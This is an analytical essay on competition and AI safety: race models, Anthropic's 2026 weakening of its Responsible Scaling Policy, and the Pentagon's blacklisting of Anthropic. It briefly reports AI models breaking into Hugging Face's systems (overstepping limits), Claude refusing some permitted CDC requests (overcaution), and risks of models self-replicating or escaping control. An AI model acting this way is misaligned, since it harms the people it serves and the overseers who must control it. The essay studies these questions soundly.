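Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model when two competing developers release their products. Neither developer knows at the start whether its product is safe. Each can release its product in the first of two periods, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. An unsafe product causes a catastrophe in the period it is released, and its developer then pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product.

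The developers' products may share faults, for example because they rely on similar methods. A developer that releases first has an advantage because it collects user data that improves its product, and its customers may find it costly to switch later. If its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other developer arrives.

Suppose a safe product earns $100 million in each period if it has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs its developer $120 million in liability, and each product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Two developers in the market together split these sums. A developer that releases early on its own expects to lose $10 million in the first period (half of $100 million minus half of $120 million). Suppose also that the private test finds every fault, and that a developer with a head start keeps 75 per cent of the market. The table gives each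 developer's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars.

| | Faults are unrelated | Both products have the same faults |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait and test | 37.5 each | 25 each |
| Both release early | 32.5 each | 20 each |
| Only one releases early | 33.75 for the early one, 31.25 for the other | 27.5 for the early one, 12.5 for the other |

When the products share the same faults, each developer does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. It can earn 27.5 instead of 25 if its rival waits, and 20 instead of 12.5 if its rival releases. Both therefore release untested products and earn less than if they had both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. When the faults are unrelated, a developer prefers to do whatever it expects its rival to do. The race can still happen, but only because each developer fears missing out if its rival releases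 first.

The race is more likely when the two developers' products have similar faults. If the faults are the same and one product turns out to be safe, the other must be safe too, so the developers will have to share the market and a head start is valuable. If the faults are unrelated, there is a fair chance that the rival's product will fail even when the patient developer's product is safe, and the patient developer will then have the whole market without needing a head start.

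A smaller head start also favours waiting. If the early developer kept only 55 per cent of the market instead of 75, waiting would be the better choice whatever the rival did, even with shared faults. Easier switching can therefore help safety even if no customer switches for safety reasons, because a developer that takes time to test its product loses fewer sales.

When private tests are poor, similar products can also lead developers to wait too long before releasing. If both products have the same faults, each developer can find out whether its own is safe by letting the other go first. Each may wait for the other, although they would earn more together if both released at once. As the chance that a product is unsafe rises, the typical problem changes from releasing too early to waiting too long. When that chance is high enough, neither developer releases early, which is also best for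 their joint profit.

Liability can partly correct a developer's incentive to release a product too early. If customers gain as much from a safe product as its developer earns, the developer receives half of the total benefit. Making it liable for half of the total harm then gives it the right incentive, as long as it has no competitors. With a competitor, it may still release too early, so Choi and colleagues see a case for rules that directly prevent premature release.

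They leave out price competition and most differences between products, and they assume how the market is divided instead of deriving it from customers' choices. They suggest, however, that the first developer's larger share could partly reflect a premium for safety, since its product has survived a period of use and the newcomer's has not. If so, customers who prefer a proven product may unintentionally encourage developers to release early, because products become proven through use.

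### A race that firms join even when they expect to lose by it

The third model from 2026 has no customers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that compete to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI will cause an existential catastrophe.

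In this model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Merging firms without changing their total resources has the opposite effect.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at a critical market size. Below this size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, while above it they expect to lose but race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can then spend more on safety as well as on speed. In a more crowded market, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power, a common proposal for slowing AI, could therefore reduce safety in some markets and improve it in others.

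Firms race at an expected loss because staying out does not protect them. Suppose two firms each have an even chance of winning a prize worth $100 billion, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost every firm $1,000 billion, whoever wins. A firm that races can expect 50 − 200 = −$150 billion. If it drops out and its rival continues, it can expect −$200 billion. Both would prefer that nobody raced, but neither gains by dropping out alone. Making the catastrophe ten times as costly changes the totals to −$1,950 billion and −$2,000 billion, so racing is still better by $50 billion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result for the timing of AGI, in which the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the decision because every competitor would suffer it.

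The cancellation holds only if one firm's withdrawal leaves the risk unchanged. If dropping out reduced the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 14 per cent, the firm's expected payoff would be −$140 billion, so it would do better to leave. A large developer's withdrawal could plausibly reduce the risk, since it might let rivals slow down. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. A publicly funded project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect.

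This is a reason to doubt that having more developers in the market is better for safety. Ferejohn's voters had more control when there were many parties, but customers who spread their spending across many AI developers to keep their options open may also help fund a more crowded race.

Tsoy reaches the opposite conclusion about competition from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, largely because they study different harms. The accidents in Tsoy's model are frequent and cost the responsible company money, so a safer company can undersell its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study existential catastrophe, which happens once and harms careful and careless firms equally, while the fastest firm wins the prize. The same developer may face both kinds of competition, and could work hard to stop its chatbot giving bad legal advice while neglecting precautions against losing control of a future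 model.

### Users who judge the regulator

An earlier model gives users more influence, though it doesn't let them compare developers. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory, in which people copy others who are doing better instead of calculating the best choice. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. The regulators, which can be public agencies or private auditors, receive funding only when users adopt AI.

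In the basic version of the model, regulators receive the same funding whether or not they enforce the rules, and enforcement costs money, so they stop enforcing. Developers then stop complying. If unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, people use it anyway, and if it does more harm than good, they stop using it. Harsher penalties for developers make no difference, because regulators don't impose them.

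Rewarding regulators for each unsafe developer they catch helps only for a time. Once most developers comply, few are left to catch, so enforcement is no longer worthwhile and regulators stop. Unsafe developers then return, regulators start enforcing again, and the cycle repeats.

Alalawi and colleagues then let users see each regulator's reputation and refuse AI systems overseen by regulators with a bad reputation. A regulator that neglects its work now loses its funding. In one of their examples, funding is worth 4 to a regulator and enforcement costs 0.5, so regulators are better off enforcing the rules. Developers then have a reason to comply, since following the rules costs them 0.5 and the penalty for breaking them is 1.5. Users can therefore trust the AI systems they adopt without judging a developer's safety themselves.

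The arrangement fails if enforcement is expensive. In another example, enforcement costs the regulator 5, more than the funding is worth, so the regulator has no reason to enforce even if every user insists on it. Discerning users may then be worse off than undiscerning ones, because they refuse AI that would have been useful despite its faults. Evaluating the most capable models takes expensive hardware and scarce expertise, so Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments pay to build up evaluation capacity.

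Users in this model cannot switch from a careless developer to a careful one. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic model would let users choose which AI system to use, and that theirs does not fully capture the race between developers. The model also assumes that the regulator's reputation is public and accurate. Judging a few regulators may be easier than judging many complex products, but users who cannot tell whether an AI system is safe may also struggle to tell whether a regulator has tested it properly.

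### What buyers can see in each model

| Model | What buyers can see | Why carelessness costs a firm money |
|---|---|---|
| Shaked and Sutton | The quality of every product, before they buy | Buyers pay less for a worse product |
| Tsoy | Prices, but not the risk of accidents | Accidents lead to fines and a worse reputation |
| Choi and colleagues | Whether a product is safe, after one period of use | The developer is liable for part of the harm and must withdraw the product |
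| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Nothing, as there are no buyers | A catastrophe harms every firm |
| Alalawi and colleagues | The regulator's reputation | The regulator imposes penalties |

Shaked and Sutton's model is the only one of these in which buyers compare the quality of rival products and choose between them, and it is not about AI. Buyers of AI can judge some parts of its safety but not others, so a single developer could face the incentives of several of these models at once. It could improve the parts that buyers can judge and cut back on the rest.

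The models also differ in how long buyers must wait to learn whether a product is safe. Choi and colleagues assume that one period of use is enough. That is reasonable for a fault that shows up in ordinary use within months. But a first year without a disaster is weak evidence about the risk of a rare one, so the developer would have its head start while its customers had learned almost nothing about that risk.

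## Anthropic's 2026 policy change and safety rules that depend on rivals

A developer that pauses work to make a model safer may give its rivals the kind of head start that Choi and colleagues describe. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause anyway if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first safety frameworks, which are published policies that match safeguards to model capabilities. The promise gave buyers a visible difference between Anthropic and other developers. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew it, partly because it thought that pausing while rivals carried on could make the world less safe.

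### The promise to pause

The policy covered catastrophes that a model directly causes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its models were then at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to have security that criminals were unlikely to break. Before Anthropic could release the model, expert testers had to try and fail to get it to help cause a catastrophe.

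Anthropic would test its models every three months and whenever the effective computing power behind them had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready by then, it would pause training. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had.

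Anthropic could move a model to a lower level if, for instance, defences against biological attacks improved. A footnote barred it from doing so on the grounds that other companies' models were just as dangerous, since that might start a "race to the bottom". The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in which case Anthropic might loosen its rules after consulting governments.

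The board could change any of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body Anthropic had set up. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, acknowledged that people could easily think the company's commitments were more binding than they were. He added that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. But the 2023 emergency exception was much narrower than the warning he described, and the footnote suggested the opposite.

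### How Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic had already loosened several parts of the policy. Its version history (Anthropic, 2026) shows that in October 2024 it extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six, after completing one round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, when it first applied level 3 safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by ordinary users was the greater danger.

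By then the rule about rivals had changed too. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

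Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, made this exception the basis of the whole policy. It has one list of precautions that the company plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding list that the company recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

The difference is largest for models that could greatly speed up AI research. The 2025 version required Anthropic to protect such a model against theft by foreign states, at a minimum. Version 3.0 instead recommends roughly that level of protection to the industry. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, and publish what it finds.

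In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its assessment of the danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Outside experts must review the report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and it will grade its own progress on them.

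### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its tests were inconclusive. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Without clear evidence, it struggled to persuade other companies and governments to act. Second, American politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

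All three stemmed from what Anthropic called a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

How convincing this is depends on the kind of risk. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one willing model, so a pause by one of three similar developers does little to stop the attack. But if each of the three has a separate 1 per cent chance this year of losing control of a model, a pause by one cuts the total risk by about a third, from about 3 per cent to about 2 per cent. Anthropic could reply that its absence would make the other two more reckless, but nobody has good evidence on whether it would.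 Every developer could also make this argument, so all three could carry on, like the firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that race even when they expect to end up worse off.

The timing gives some reason for suspicion. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic reported that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The old rules were therefore close to requiring more of the company. Anthropic presented this as a reason for candour, saying that it could have defined the stricter levels loosely enough to meet easily but chose to change the policy openly before reaching them.

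### Rules that rise and fall with rivals

Version 3.0 still contains three commitments that depend on competitors, and OpenAI has a similar clause. A "highly capable" model here is one that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as AI or weapons development.

| Developer | What would trigger the rule | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
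| Anthropic | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic | Every rival that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it is safe | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| Anthropic | One rival adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
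| OpenAI | One rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly adjust its own requirements |

OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the 2025 version of its safety framework, that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety advisers makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

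Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 had a similar condition. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Meta's framework of the same month could have a similar effect. Its most serious risk level applied to models that would enable a catastrophe nobody could cause without them, so a Meta model might no longer qualify if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one.

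A single careless rival is enough to justify weaker safeguards under OpenAI's clause. It is also enough to release Anthropic from its second commitment, which requires Anthropic to match its relevant rivals only if all of them are careful. The least careful developer has the most influence over both policies. Anthropic's first commitment avoids this problem but applies only when Anthropic is clearly ahead, which is unlikely to last when leading models are so close in capability.

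One careful rival can trigger the third commitment, and there may already be a test case. In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI introduced closer monitoring of its most capable training runs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent more computing power. If it is much better than Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic could run it at no greater cost than OpenAI does, Anthropic should make a significant effort to match it. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether either condition holds, because the necessary information is inside the two companies.

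OpenAI's conduct that month also shows that a developer can slow down without waiting for its rivals. It paused some of its training for two weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level of hacking ability. But a pause of weeks sets a developer back much less than the open-ended pause that Anthropic promised in 2023.

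### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which rivals copied its precautions and tried to improve on them. It believes this partly worked, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its first version in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic. Some companies also began to use filters that block help with biological weapons, like those Anthropic had built for level 3. The filters are stronger evidence of a race to the top than the frameworks, because they cost money to run and sometimes annoy customers, while a document is cheap to produce.

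It is difficult to know how much of this Anthropic caused. The idea for such policies came from Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a research group that tested models for dangerous capabilities, and other developers could have taken it directly from them. Governments wanted the policies too. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's support for the approach in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the next year, many developers promised governments to publish frameworks. Anthropic may have shown that such a policy was practical, but its rivals probably would have written something similar within a year or two.

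Its more lasting influence may be on the law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how its practices fit these new requirements, and kept the older one for practices that go beyond them. A precaution that one developer chose can therefore become a duty for all of them. Buyers then have less to choose between because the worst developers have had to improve.

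A more direct case of matching came in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Amodei had also called for the industry to coordinate its pace, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested this was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI's quick response fits the idea that rivals copy a company that visibly takes the lead. But both companies were under heavy public and political scrutiny after the summer's hacking incidents, so OpenAI may have been responding to that as much as to Anthropic.

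As of November 2026, it was unclear how far either company had carried out its pledge. The value of embedded evaluators depends on what they can see, whether they can publish without permission, and whether the company can dismiss them. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's precautions, but a company's description of its own work can't replace an evaluator's.

OpenAI may also have borrowed from Anthropic in October, when it reorganised its Model Spec, its public guide to model behaviour, around five core values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* noted that the guide resembles the written "constitution" Anthropic uses to shape its own models. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully follow the new guide, so for now buyers can compare the two companies' documents more easily than their models.

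### Whether competition removed the promise

Another interpretation is that Anthropic gave up a costly promise because buyers did not reward it. The inequality for when a buyer switches shows why such a promise would be hard to sell. Most of the harm a pause could prevent would fall on people other than the buyers, and buyers could not know whether Anthropic would pause. If it did, they would be left with older models while their competitors got newer ones.

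Anthropic's choices about what to keep and what to drop fit this interpretation. It kept the level 3 safeguards, which it had found it could run at reasonable cost, and dropped the open-ended commitment that could have made it fall behind the leading developers. In 2023 it had promised to prepare its finances for a pause, but the governance commitments in version 3.0 include no such promise. The same pattern would also appear if no single company could implement the stricter safeguards, as Anthropic maintains. A developer with no competitors might also have given up on security that RAND considered impossible, but it could not have argued that a pause would let less careful developers set the pace.

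There is little direct evidence of how buyers affected the decision. Anthropic did not mention lost sales, and none of the four ways it had hoped the policy would work relied on customers. It expected the policy to put pressure on its own staff, other developers and governments. Buyers may have mattered mainly because too few of them were willing to pay more for a developer that might pause, leaving Anthropic unable to afford to be one.

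The two interpretations are compatible because they concern different parts of the policy. Rivals copied the parts that were easy to adopt or clearly useful, such as frameworks and filters. The promise to pause regardless of what others did was the most demanding part. OpenAI made room for exceptions in its own framework while Anthropic's promise was still formally in place, so changes at both companies narrowed the difference between them.

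The developers also differed more in what they promised than in what they did. Rivals' conduct never forced Anthropic to choose between pausing and falling behind. A buyer who chose Anthropic for its promise would have received much the same product the day before the policy change as the day after.

### What corporate buyers can rely on

Advisers to corporate technology buyers mostly responded by telling them not to rely on any developer's promises. In TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback*, Dion Hinchliffe of the analyst firm Futurum Research recommended that companies keep their own rules for AI separate from any supplier's policies and spread their risk over several models. Bret Greenstein of the consultancy West Monroe, who has moved clients between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, thought the products were roughly equivalent for most users, so the choice depended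 on cost, risk and the difficulty of switching. He also saw executives buying quickly for fear of missing out.

These are the views of a few advisers, not a sample of buyers. TechTarget discussed the policy change together with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which peaked three days later, so some of the reaction was to the dispute. Jerry Shu, a co-founder of the software company Daylit, even found the episode reassuring, because he thought the dispute made it easier for companies to choose a developer that shared their values. Choosing this way works only if the developer keeps those values for the length of the contract, and Anthropic has continued to revise its policy.

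By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in less than three years, five of them since February. Some of the later changes strengthened outside oversight. Since April the Trust has been able to request an external review and has had to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also made clear that it remained free to pause. The July version says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where its rules did not require it, but that promise is too loose for buyers to hold the company to.

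Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July. The July version specified that the threshold would not be crossed if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. There may be good technical reasons for this, but Anthropic also uses the threshold to determine which models are highly capable, and therefore when an outside review becomes compulsory and when two of the three commitments about rivals apply. Anthropic both defines the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it.

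Anthropic must publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, with a record of what has changed, so customers can at least find out if a promise has been weakened. It also commissions an outside check, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Such a check may catch a company that breaks its rules, but one that relaxes them first will pass.

A large customer could ask for more in its contract, such as 60 days' notice before the developer weakens a safeguard and the right to leave without a penalty. These terms would make switching easier but would not oblige the developer to keep the safeguard. Switching may still be hard. Greenstein pointed out that a company can fairly easily replace a model that runs behind its own software, but staff who have come to like a tool such as Claude Code are much harder to move.

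Buyers are best protected by safeguards they control themselves. Hinchliffe advised companies to run their own guardrails, audits and monitoring, so that a change in a developer's policy does not disrupt their work. A bank that checks every answer before a customer sees it is safer whatever Anthropic or OpenAI decides. But these checks cover only the bank's own use of the model. They don't stop someone else from using it to plan an attack, and they don't help the developer keep control of its next model. The promise to pause was about those dangers.

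## The Pentagon, Anthropic and other governments that cut off one developer

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's weaker policy took effect, chief executive Dario Amodei met Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, to defend two other safety limits. Anthropic would not let the US military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that work without human control. Hegseth wanted both limits removed. When Anthropic refused, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Buyers usually struggle to see how developers differ on safety. In this case the Pentagon could read the difference in a contract, and it preferred developers with fewer limits.

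### The contract and the two limits

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes a relationship that had gone well until then. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's version of Claude had looser terms than the commercial one, which allowed it to use the model for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

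In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put a clause similar to "all lawful uses" in every contract for AI services.

Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, so a better model might one day remove the objection. On surveillance, he worried that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. An agency that promised to obey the law could still, for instance, buy the location records of millions of people and have a model work out who attends which church or protest. Amodei accepted that military decisions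 belonged to the Pentagon and offered to help it move to another supplier.

At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label traditionally associated with foreign adversaries, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026). Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, even though this would treat Claude as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

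Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all companies that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two separate laws.

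### The government's reasons

Hegseth objected mainly on principle. The armed forces answer to the president and the public, and he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Someone who shares this view could add that Amodei is unelected, so if the law on surveillance is out of date, Congress should change it.

The Pentagon also had practical concerns. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a four-page memo that the military would depend on a "black box" whose maker had become hostile and might disable or alter it during a war. He later said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits, which would work poorly during a missile attack. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation.

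Anthropic rebutted some of these concerns in the lawsuit. It showed, without contradiction, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The government then relied on a different risk, that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral views into the next version of Claude.

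That concern is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a set of principles and no test can show how a model will respond to every order. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, although the agency was using the commercial model and Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. One of the judges who later heard the case called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

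But every developer's model is a black box, and the government conceded that Anthropic's was no riskier than the rest. The government's case against Anthropic therefore depended on whether the company would act on its disagreement. The America First Policy Institute supports the Pentagon's position. In the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier creates uncertainty simply by reserving control over lawful military uses. But Lin found that Anthropic's terms had included the same limits for two years without the Pentagon treating them as a security risk.

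### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one.

| Measure | What it did | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin permanently barred the agencies she ruled against from carrying it out |
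| Hegseth's announcement | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under section 3252 of the defence code | Kept Anthropic out of sensitive military systems | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

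The two laws define the risk differently. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the description. The 2018 Act covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing such a risk, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but thought the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law for hostile or deceptive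 manipulation.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, which matters more for other developers. The Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and he wrote the memo only after Hegseth had announced the designation. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit concluded instead that Anthropic lost the work because it refused a contract term. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, in support of this view, the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published articles on it.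 Michael's email fits this account too, since a department that only wanted to punish a critic had no reason to keep working on the contract.

Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her injunction allows it to end its contracts lawfully. Even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, the Pentagon can reject a developer for having too many safety limits.

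Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that Michael still called Anthropic a risk on 20 November, saying its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much wider than the two in Lin's order, so Michael may have had Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms in mind.

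### Why a large buyer may prefer weaker limits

A buyer's attitude to a limit depends on whom the limit protects. If an autonomous drone mistakes American soldiers for the enemy, the Pentagon suffers directly, so it has its own reason to want reliable weapons. Mass surveillance mostly harms the people under surveillance, while the agency gains information. So w, the buyer's share of the harm in the inequality for when a buyer switches, is close to zero, and the limit counts as a missing capability. Public agencies answer to citizens, but citizens can object to surveillance only if they find out about it.

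The Pentagon's punishment also worked in the opposite direction from the kind Ferejohn described, in which voters remove a lazy politician so that the next one will work harder. Lin found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic, and the obvious lesson for other developers was to ask for fewer limits, or at least to complain less in public.

Most of the Pentagon's power over Anthropic came from its influence on other buyers. Its own contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic expected the full set of measures to cost it between half and all of its revenue from military contractors and related clients, and to reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug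 Administration, which is unrelated to defence. A bank that disliked Anthropic's policies, by contrast, could stop buying from it but could not tell its suppliers to do the same.

Lin's ruling limits this power, because she found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. The surviving designation covers only their work for the Pentagon, but its effect could be wider. The National Law Review points out that a contractor may not know whether the ban covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a military contract. Some contractors may find it simpler to remove all Anthropic products.

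The appeals court's reasoning also creates more legal risk for developers selling to the Pentagon if they train their models to refuse prohibited uses than if they only write the limits into their terms. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Training is the better safeguard because customers find a model's refusals much harder to ignore than a contract term. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to offer governments separate models with fewer built-in refusals, as Anthropic already did to some extent.

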